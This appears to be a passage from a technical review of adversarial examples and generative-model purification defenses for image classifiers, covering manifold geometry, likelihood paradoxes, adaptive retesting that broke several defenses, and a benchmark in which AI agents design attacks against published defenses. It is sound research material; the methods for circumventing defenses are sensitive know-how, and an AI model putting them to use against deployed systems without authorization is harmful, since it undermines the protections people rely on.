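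Most of the images fooled only the classifier they were made for. Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the images that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' network and that people had confirmed. A normally trained ResNet labeled 92.7% correctly, and Kolter and Wong's classifier 84.3%. Adding a little optimized pixel noise to the images lowered these figures to 73.8% and 63.0%.

They did not test any purifier. A perfect projector onto the same AC-GAN would return these images unchanged, but a purifier built on a different model might alter them enough for the classifier to label them correctly.

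Attackers can now use diffusion models to search more realistic images. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model toward images that a classifier misclassifies, without adding a perturbation afterwards. Its images fooled the attacked classifier about as often as the best current attacks did, and they fooled other classifiers much more often. They also resembled known test errors more closely than images from an earlier method that steers the diffusion model with the attacked classifier alone. These results fit Stutz and colleagues' view that errors on the manifold are ordinary generalization errors, which different classifiers may well share.

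### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, give the most detailed account of why adversarial examples should lie off the manifold. In their model, the decision boundary between cat and dog images lies almost flat against the whole manifold, rather than cutting across it between the two classes. Shallow dimples in the boundary pass below each cat image and above each dog image.

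They argue that training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary first moves close to the manifold, because each misclassified image pulls it nearer. It then bends slightly around individual images to classify them correctly. Bending is easiest if the classifier's output changes steeply in directions perpendicular to the manifold, where no training data constrains it. A tiny step in such a direction then crosses the boundary, and it looks like noise because it doesn't lead toward images of the other class.

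Shamir and colleagues could observe both phases directly in two and three dimensions. For real images, they trained autoencoders and used the decoder to approximate the manifold near each image by a flat surface, with 16 dimensions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They split PGD perturbations into a part along this surface and a part perpendicular to it, and ran attacks that could move only along the surface or only away from it.

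Attacks restricted to perpendicular directions needed at most 3% more distortion than unrestricted attacks, while those restricted to the surface needed several times as much distortion as unrestricted attacks. The middle columns of the table follow from the average ratios that Shamir and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Part of the perturbation along the surface, as a share of its length | Same share for a random direction | Distortion of on-surface attack, relative to unrestricted attack |
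|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27% | 14% | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 18% | 20% | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 18% | 15% | 5.7 times |

The main problem with this evidence is that almost any random direction is nearly perpendicular to the manifold when the space has many more dimensions than the manifold. The perturbations were more perpendicular than random directions only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. On MNIST, their component along the manifold was almost twice as large as expected by chance. Shamir and colleagues suggest this may be because even a linear classifier can separate the digits.

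The extra distortion has the same explanation. If the classifier is roughly linear near an image, with gradient g, an attack along the manifold can use only Pg, the part of g that lies along the manifold, so it needs ‖g‖/‖Pg‖ times the distortion of an unrestricted attack. From the shares in the table, this ratio should be about 3.7 for MNIST, 5.6 for CIFAR-10 and 5.5 for ImageNet, close to what Shamir and colleagues measured. Gradients pointing in random directions would have given 7, 4.9 and 6.5. So the figures show that attacks along the manifold are harder, but not that training has steepened the perpendicular directions in particular. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) had already stressed the simpler point that a low-dimensional manifold leaves many directions in which to attack.

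The difficulty of on-manifold attacks also depends on the surface used to represent the manifold. Athalye and colleagues' latent-code attack on MNIST needed 46% more distortion than an attack on the undefended classifier, compared with 264% more here, but they used a different classifier and the curved surface of a GAN instead of a flat approximation. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for approximately on-manifold attacks than for off-manifold ones, and concludes that leaving the manifold may not fully explain adversarial examples. Shamir and colleagues name transfer as the main open problem for their model, which doesn't yet explain why the same perturbation often fools very different classifiers.

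Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the regions off the manifold directly. They repeatedly started from random noise and changed it until a classifier assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence, then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spanned. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these images spanned about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of one class by the same measure. A region that spans almost every dimension passes close to every image, including images of other classes.

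Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions that had fewer dimensions and were farther from random noise. These two measurements are not independent. Random noise spans all 3,072 dimensions, so if a network accepts images very close to the starting noise, the estimated dimension will be near the maximum whatever the region's shape. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, and most of the images found in them still looked like noise. Recognizable animals appeared only in the few classes whose regions had the fewest dimensions.

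## Where a learned manifold departs from the real data

A purifier projects inputs onto a model's approximation of the data manifold. This approximation can include images that would never occur naturally, so a purified image may still be unnatural. It can also leave out some natural images, which the purifier then has to replace with something else. Both faults can cause errors even if the true manifold contains no adversarial examples.

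### Images between the clusters

Handwritten digits probably form separate clusters, since few images are halfway between a 0 and a 1. But a GAN's latent codes usually come from a single Gaussian, which covers the latent space without gaps, and its generator is continuous. Moving from a code for a 0 to a code for a 1 therefore changes the image gradually, and on the way the generator must produce images that are neither digit. In *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) state a lemma that the generator's images form one connected set if its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the code, is finite.

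Suppose each image is a single number, and real images lie between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. The latent code is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian. A generator with Lipschitz constant L = 2 needs a range of codes at least 1 wide to cross the gap of length 2 between the clusters. If it produces both clusters equally often, that range is centered on the Gaussian's peak, and at least 38% of its images fall in the gap. With L = 20 the share can drop to 4%, but it can't reach zero for any finite L.

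A steeper generator makes images outside the real data rare among random samples, but Defense-GAN searches over all codes, including improbable ones. If an attacker moves a real image from 1 to 0.5, projecting it onto the real data would return it to 1. A perfect search of the generator's range would instead find a code for 0.5 and leave the attacked image unchanged.

### The topology theorem

Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, tried to turn this intuition into a theorem about probability density. They assume that each class has its own separate manifold and that each data point is a point on one of these manifolds plus noise. They consider the region where the density is at least a threshold λ*.

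Let δ* be a distance beyond which the noise density is always below λ*. If λ* is low enough and any two classes are more than 2δ* apart, the region contains all the manifolds, and each connected piece of it contains at most one class. Jang and colleagues then apply this result to generative models, in a theorem that compares the region with the corresponding region for generated data. Its conditions are:

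- The latent codes come from a mixture of n_Z Gaussians.
- The generator is continuous.
- The data have n_X class manifolds, and n_Z < n_X.

Under the theorem's conditions, the two regions have different numbers of connected pieces. As a corollary, there is a point where the generated density is at least λ* but the real density is below λ*. Invert-and-Classify, which searches a generator's outputs much as Defense-GAN does, could return such a point.

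The proof wrongly assumes that the most probable codes produce the region of highest output density. A generator can lower the density of those outputs by stretching that part of latent space. In one dimension, a continuous function can turn a single Gaussian into an exact mixture of two well-separated Gaussians, so the theorem is false as stated.

Such a function has to be extremely steep. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved that producing two equally likely Gaussian clusters, each with standard deviation σ and with centers a distance d apart, requires

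L ≥ σ · exp(d² / 8σ²)

Suppose a generator maps a standard one-dimensional Gaussian onto two equally weighted Gaussian clusters, each with standard deviation σ, whose centers are d apart. Its Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the output can change with the input, must be at least 90σ when d = 6σ and about 270,000σ when d = 10σ. If the clusters are completely disconnected, no finite L is enough. Designers often limit L to keep training stable, so in practice a generator fed from one Gaussian will put some images between well-separated clusters, much as Jang and colleagues argued.

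### Projection errors on toy data

Jang and colleagues tested Invert-and-Classify on three two-dimensional datasets: two interlocking half-moons, three spiral arms, and two concentric circles. They used a reversible generative model, whose codes have as many dimensions as the data. Such a model can reproduce any point exactly, so an unrestricted search would return every input unchanged. To prevent this, they penalized improbable codes.

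The ordinary model used one fewer Gaussian than there were classes to draw its codes, and plots of its high-density regions showed bridges between the classes. The proposed remedy is a class-aware model, which gives each class its own Gaussian and trains it only on that class. To project an input, the model runs one search from each Gaussian, keeps each search near the Gaussian where it started, and selects the result closest to the input.

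Jang and colleagues tested both versions by moving points 0.2 away from their curve at right angles, purifying them, and measuring how far they ended up from the originals. The table shows the mean distances.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Class-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

With the ordinary model, purification left points at least three times as far from the originals as the attack had. Some searches started on the wrong curve and stayed there, while others ended on a bridge. The class-aware model reduced the error by more than 70%, probably in part because it always tried every class and so had better starting points. Its average error on the spirals was still larger than 0.4, the most that exact projection could produce after an attack moved a point by 0.2.

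The remedy also requires knowing more than the number of classes. When Jang and colleagues placed the two Gaussians side by side instead of one above the other, the class-aware model again connected the half-moons. On the circles, the model produced the right number of pieces, but the pieces weren't closed rings. A reversible continuous map can't turn a solid blob into a ring.

None of these tests used an attack designed against the purifier. Morlock and Wang tried a related idea on MNIST. They added a loss to Defense-VAE to gather each digit's codes into a separate cluster. Accuracy under six ordinary attacks rose to at least 98%, but under the overpowered attack it was 32.9% with the new loss and 33.5% without it. Separating the classes evidently didn't remove the weaknesses that this attack exploits.

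### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

PixelDefend relies on likelihood, rather than an explicit surface, to identify natural images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a reversible model that gives exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while photographs of house numbers from SVHN averaged 2.389. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model gave much higher likelihood to the house numbers, even though its training data contained no images of that kind.

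PixelCNN and variational autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10 also gave higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Averaging five Glow models or stopping training early didn't remove the effect. Images of a single uniform color got the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits. A model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) measured how this affects a detector that flags improbable images. They trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and computed the area under the ROC curve for other datasets, where 0.5 is chance and values below 0.5 mean that the detector tends to rank images in the wrong order. The last column shows a corrected score, explained below.

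| Other images | Likelihood alone | Corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Single color | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Song and colleagues had noted a similar asymmetry in their conclusion, writing that PixelCNN is "only sensitive in one direction" because perturbations that lower an image's probability are easier to detect than those that raise it. PixelDefend's p-value detector flags only improbable images, so a blank image or a house number would normally pass.

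An attacker limited to small changes can't turn a photograph of a dog into a house number, so these results alone don't show that PixelDefend is easy to fool. But Uesato and colleagues had found small perturbations that fooled the classifier and made images more probable than the clean originals.

### Why simple images score so well

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a partial explanation in 2018. Images of house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but their pixel values vary less, so they lie near the middle of the CIFAR-10 distribution, where the density is higher. Moving an image's pixel values toward middle gray also raised its likelihood.

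Serrà and colleagues attributed the effect to image complexity. When they averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. Across datasets, likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 correlated with compressed file size at below −0.9. Their corrected score therefore subtracts the compressed size from the number of bits needed to encode the image under the model. This greatly improved detection of simple images but hardly helped with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10.

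A model may also rarely generate the images to which it assigns the highest density. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the center, but almost every sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 away from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that natural inputs should likewise lie where most samples fall, which need not be where density is highest. PixelDefend's ideal purifier would return the most probable image within a set distance of the input, which may be smoother than a natural photograph. The greedy algorithm used in practice fell well short of that optimum, since its outputs were still less probable than clean images.

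*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why models don't generate the simple images to which they give high likelihood. Probability is density times volume, and simple images vary in fewer directions, so they occupy very little volume. A model can therefore give them high density but almost no total probability.

### Natural images the model cannot reproduce

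If the generator can't produce a particular natural image, the purifier returns a substitute, even without an attack. Suppose a generator covers 90% of natural images, and after purification the classifier correctly labels 99% of those and half of the substitutes. Clean accuracy is then 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50% = 94.1%. The defender could reject images with a large reconstruction error, but that only replaces some of the errors with rejections of unattacked images.

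Projection can greatly reduce clean accuracy on complex photographs. Defense-GAN reduced it from 95% to 44% on CIFAR-10 in tests by Lin and colleagues, and Invert-and-Classify reduced it from 97% to 84% on CelebA.

PixelDefend reduced clean accuracy less, because it starts from the input and can change each color value only slightly. With a VGG classifier, clean accuracy fell from 89% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 92% to 89% on Fashion MNIST. PixelCNN gives every image some probability, so no image is strictly outside the model's range, but the purifier replaces unusual natural details with more probable ones.

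A GAN can also leave out real images as a result of avoiding the unnatural ones that lie between clusters. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains that a generator that covers every cluster has to produce some of these unnatural images, and that it can produce fewer by dropping some clusters partly or entirely. Tanielian and colleagues proved that for a generator of fixed steepness that keeps covering the same share of the data, the share of realistic outputs falls toward zero as the number of equally likely clusters grows.

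### What better generative models would cure

Missing images are the easiest fault to fix, since a model with more capacity and training data can cover more of the natural images. But a purifier's model must cover them without also covering the perturbed images around them. The reversible models that Jang and colleagues used can reproduce every natural image, but also every adversarial one.

Better models can also generate fewer images between clusters. In experiments by Salmona and colleagues, diffusion models fitted separate clusters without a very steep network, because they build an image in many steps and learn only the direction of each step. However, *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) found that diffusion models still often generate samples between nearby clusters, where there are no real data, although more training data made such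 samples rarer.

A closer fit to the training data does not necessarily fix likelihood. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a formula that shows why. For training data P, other data Q and a model p, the difference in average log-likelihood is

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable the data are. Training reduces only KL(P ‖ p). If Q has much lower entropy than P, it can get the higher likelihood even when that term is close to zero.

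A Glow model trained on house numbers encoded them at 2.057 bits per dimension, and one trained on CIFAR-10 encoded them at 2.389. Training on CIFAR-10 instead of house numbers therefore added 0.33 bits per dimension. This is much smaller than the difference between the datasets: house numbers take 1.41 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 images when each is encoded by a model trained on its own dataset.

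A perfect model of CIFAR-10 could be altered to generate a house number once in a million images with almost no change in its fit to CIFAR-10. Encoding a house number would take only about 20 bits more than under a perfect model of house numbers. Because house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 images by roughly 4,300 bits per image, the altered model would still give them the higher likelihood.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) make a more general objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Rewriting the data in different coordinates can change which of two images has the higher density, even though no information is lost. The objection doesn't apply directly to PixelCNN, which assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, because relabeling those values leaves their probabilities unchanged.

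Newer models have the same bias. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found it in diffusion models, and *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) found it in a related type of model that moves noise toward images along nearly straight paths. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) trained models on a single, very complex CIFAR-10 image. A Glow model trained this way ranked the test images by likelihood in much the same order as one trained on the whole dataset, with simple images first (rank correlation between 0.84 and 0.89). Lu, Hao and Chen don't claim to know why models favor simple images.

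Changing the score can help even when improving the model doesn't. As another option besides the complexity correction, Kamkari and colleagues combine likelihood with an estimate of how many directions the model allows an image to vary in, and accept only images that score high on both. Both groups tested their scores on ordinary images from other datasets, not on images designed to pass the test.

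## Later versions of projection and what retesting found

Defense-GAN's search for a latent code was slow, and the search's errors provided part of the protection. Several later systems kept the generative model but replaced the search with an encoder that computes the code in a single pass. This also removed the long loop that attackers had struggled to differentiate through, so these systems needed adaptive tests even more than Defense-GAN did.

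### Encoders in place of the search

Defense-VAE, by Li and Ji, uses a variational autoencoder. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes of 128 numbers, and the system draws a code z from it. An ordinary variational autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, but Li and Ji gave theirs an attacked image x̂ and trained it to output the clean original x, by minimizing

−E[ log p(x | z) ] + KL( q(z | x̂) ‖ p(z) )

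The first term penalizes the decoder if the clean image is improbable given the code. The second keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a standard Gaussian p(z). For each clean training image, Li and Ji made 12 adversarial versions, using FGSM, a randomized FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack at four settings each. Defense-VAE thus combines a short latent code like Defense-GAN's with APE-GAN's training on pairs of adversarial and clean images.

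Li and Ji's method purified 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images in 9 seconds, compared with 442 for Defense-GAN. The table shows average accuracy in percent across several classifiers. The white-box columns average over the three attacks used in training, and the black-box column covers FGSM only. Li and Ji copied the Defense-GAN figures from the original paper.

| System | MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, black-box |
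|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | 97.4 | 82.6 | 49.1 |
| Defense-VAE | 94.9 | 79.2 | 76.8 |
| Defense-VAE, classifier retrained on its outputs | 96.1 | 84.5 | 80.5 |
| Defense-VAE, both networks tuned together | 97.6 | 86.3 | 80.9 |

Defense-VAE was slightly less accurate than Defense-GAN in the white-box tests with the original classifier. Its large lead in the black-box test may be due in large part to training, because Defense-VAE was trained to remove FGSM perturbations, while Defense-GAN was trained only on clean images. When Li and Ji left the Carlini-Wagner attack out of training, accuracy under that attack on Fashion-MNIST fell from 74–87%, depending on the classifier, to 31–44%. Adding the similar DeepFool attack to training raised it back to 72–85%.

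Li and Ji report no attack computed through Defense-VAE's autoencoder, although its encoder and decoder are easy to differentiate. Morlock and Wang ran the overpowered attack on MNIST. Defense-VAE kept 33.5% accuracy and an ordinary variational autoencoder trained to reproduce digits kept 19.9%, so training Defense-VAE on attacked images helped a little. Morlock and Wang's own system, MAD-VAE, kept only 28.4% with both of its additional losses.

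Morlock and Wang classify both Defense-GAN and Defense-VAE as defenses that obfuscate gradients. Defense-GAN's search does obfuscate them, but in Defense-VAE only the random draw of the code does, and an attacker can average over that randomness.

Two more systems used encoders. Luo and Pfister (2018), in *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, purified images patch by patch so that one model could handle images of any size. Under moderate to severe attacks, their system beat or closely matched JPEG compression at its best quality setting. JPEG compression is a weak baseline, because it has little effect on an attacker who uses BPDA. Lin and colleagues trained an encoder for their inverted GAN. It preserved the content of CIFAR-10 photographs better than direct search did, but still poorly.

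### One autoencoder per digit

All these systems pass the purified image to an ordinary classifier, which can be wrong even about images on the generator's surface. In 2018, Schott, Rauber and colleagues removed that classifier in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. They trained a separate variational autoencoder for each of the ten digits and let the autoencoders do the classifying:

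1. For each digit, search that digit's latent space for the code that best explains the input. A good code reproduces the input closely and is not itself improbable.
2. Score the digit by how well its best code does.
3. Return the digit with the highest score.

The search resembles Defense-GAN's, but its result serves directly as evidence for a class, without a second network to classify it. An attacker can therefore no longer look for an image on the surface of 3s that a classifier labels an 8. Such an image fits the model of 3s perfectly, so it gets the label 3 unless the model of 8s can produce it too.

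A simplified version shows why this should give some robustness. Suppose the score depends only on the L2 distance between the input and the nearest image each model can produce, and the search always finds that image. Moving the input by a distance r changes each distance by at most r. If the nearest image of a 3 is at distance 2 and the nearest image of an 8 is at distance 6, the attacker has to move the input by at least 2 to get it classified as an 8. In general, a successful attack must move the input by at least half the difference between the two distances.

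This argument also suggests that protection should depend on the norm. An L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an L2 change of up to 8.4 on an MNIST digit, far more than such a margin is likely to cover. Schott and colleagues reported better robustness than earlier models against L0 and L2 attacks, but their basic model did poorly at that L∞ budget. A second version first rounds every pixel to black or white, which erases any change of less than 0.5 to a fully black or white pixel. It did much better under L∞ attacks, but rounding suits MNIST because most of its pixels are already nearly black or white. Many of the adversarial digits that still succeeded also looked partly like the wrong class to people.

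The method is hard to extend to photographs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each image would need 1,000 searches. Even at the speed that Li and Ji measured for Defense-GAN on small grayscale images, those searches would take more than seven minutes. A photograph also contains much that has nothing to do with its class. If the model of horses reproduces grass better than the model of dogs, the method may label a dog on a lawn "horse".

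The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 included Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's generative classifiers. Like Schott and colleagues' model, these classifiers label an image according to how probable it is under a model of each class. Tramèr and colleagues defeated them by concentrating on the components that mattered most and choosing an objective that was easier to optimize. They did not attack Schott and colleagues' model, so its results stand, but their successful attack shows that classifying with a generative model is not enough to make a system robust.

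### Retesting defenses that adapt to each input

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes models that run an optimization for each input, such as Defense-GAN and the model by Schott and colleagues, because its standard attacks may not work properly on them. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) therefore chose attacks individually for nine newer defenses that adapt the input or the network at test time. They left out PixelDefend and Defense-GAN because other researchers had already analyzed them.

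Five of the nine repair the image using something learned from data. The table gives their accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The last column shows the robust accuracy of the same classifier without the repair.

| Defense | What guides the repair | Running time, relative to the classifier alone | Reported | Retested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | A model of where image density rises | 176 times | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
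| SOAP | Agreement between the outputs for two altered copies of the image | 518 times | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| ATLD+ | A network trained to recognize adversarial images | 4 times | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| AID-purifier | A network trained to recognize adversarial images | 40 times | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Contrastive purifier | A network trained to match altered views of the same image | 407 times | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |

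ADP is the closest to PixelDefend. It adds random noise to the image, then takes ten steps in the direction that a trained model estimates will raise the density. It does this for ten noise draws and averages the classifier's probabilities. The original evaluation attacked ADP with BPDA. Croce and colleagues pointed out that BPDA was unnecessary, because an attacker can differentiate through ADP's ordinary network passes. They computed the gradient directly and averaged it over 200 noise draws at each of ten attack steps. The remaining 33.7% accuracy is progress for a classifier with no robustness of its own, but several adversarially trained classifiers in the same study kept about 60% or more without a purifier.

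Attacking SOAP required a modified form of BPDA. SOAP repairs an image in five steps, repeats this with 11 different limits on the size of the repair, and keeps the result with the lowest loss. Croce and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradient over the intermediate images as well as the final one, which pushed the whole sequence toward misclassification. A warning sign in the original tests was that one-step FGSM often did more damage than PGD.

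Another of the nine defenses applies projection inside the classifier. Chen, Li and Zhang assumed that an attacked image's internal representation becomes more corrupted from layer to layer. Their system corrects the representation at each layer by moving it closer to a lower-dimensional surface learned with principal component analysis or a small autoencoder. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to drive the corrections to zero. Croce and colleagues replied that an attack could succeed even if the corrections were not zero. For small perturbations of at most 2/255, Chen, Li and Zhang had reported 50% accuracy, but Croce and colleagues measured 34.5% with an attack on the classifier alone and 5.6% with an adaptive attack.

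Some of the reported gains arose because AutoAttack, the testing software, returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example. If a researcher runs it on a classifier with 60% robust accuracy, then tests the same classifier with a purifier in front on the returned images, at least 60% of those images are clean. For the contrastive purifier, this procedure gave 67.0% accuracy. When Croce and colleagues transferred the perturbed images even where the attack had failed, accuracy was 63.9%, and an attack on the full system lowered it to 58.4%.

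Five of the nine defenses used a classifier that was already robust. None of them improved it, and four made it slightly worse. AID-purifier did help on photographs of house numbers, raising robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, or 25.0% under a longer attack. But the classifier it started from was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from ordinary adversarial training.

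### AI agents as attackers

Croce and colleagues found that the most effective attack differed from one defense to the next. Tramèr and colleagues had gone further in 2020, concluding that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues, including Tramèr, tested whether AI agents could design such attacks. They collected 51 working implementations of defenses from 46 papers and added 24 defenses from a Google self-study course, for which Carlini and Kurakin had rewritten published defenses as clear, simple exercises.

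An agent can read the paper and the code, and has to alter 1,000 images within a set budget. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defense's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy. The agents worked in four stages: run the defense, make it differentiable, try FGSM, then make the attack iterative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the real defenses, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51. When it failed at the second stage, the reason was usually that the defense contained a step with no useful derivative, the same obstacle that BPDA addresses. In one case it made up a gradient, the sum of the image's pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction.

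The benchmark includes only one of the five main projection systems, MagNet. The table shows the percent accuracy of MagNet and several later purifiers against six agents.

| Defense | No attack | Lowest accuracy under any agent's attack |
|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 71.1 | 0.1 |
| SOAP | 86.5 | 6.4 |
| Memory Defense, an autoencoder | 93.0 | 88.1 |
| ADP | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| Contrastive purifier | 88.9 | 89.5 |
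| DiffPure, a diffusion purifier | 91.1 | No working attack |

Five of the six agents broke MagNet. The version they attacked had much lower clean accuracy than Meng and Chen's. Carlini and colleagues caution that a success in the benchmark is not a definitive break, because some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned. The models' training data may also have included published attacks, although giving them the attack paper hardly improved their results.

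The agents' failures are even weaker evidence. No agent reduced ADP's accuracy, but Croce and colleagues had already reduced it to 33.7%, which would count as a success in this test. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks, so an old defense may survive such a test only because its code is old.

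The agents improved quickly. By July 2025, in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses, and a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching exercises. Agents have become far more capable since then, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do. The attacks also cost little, between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in the paper's first version.

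### Projection in 2026

Most new purifiers use diffusion models, which keep some accuracy under adaptive attacks that reduce the older systems' accuracy to almost nothing. Attacks that use more exact gradients have repeatedly reduced the diffusion purifiers' accuracy below the figures first reported, and attacks on one diffusion purifier often work on others.

Researchers now use the systems of 2017 and 2018 mainly as baselines for new defenses and targets for new attacks. Some reference works still describe them much as their designers did. In their 2025 survey, Chattopadhyay and colleagues credit Defense-GAN with "consistent effectiveness" and describe MagNet as effective against advanced attacks in black-box and gray-box settings. They also repeat the claim that the guided denoiser makes a classifier more robust to white-box attacks. Their entries on these three defenses don't mention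 any of the attacks that broke them, although the survey discusses BPDA in connection with other defenses.

The survey's table of best results has the same gap. The guided denoiser's 72.2% on ImageNet matches its accuracy against attacks computed on a different, undefended network. The table lists MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as the datasets used for Defense-GAN, but its best result is 49.3% on CIFAR-10. Samangouei and colleagues had reported no results on CIFAR-10. The table also lists MagNet at 94% on MNIST, although Carlini and Wagner's attack had succeeded against MagNet on that dataset 99% of the time in 2017.
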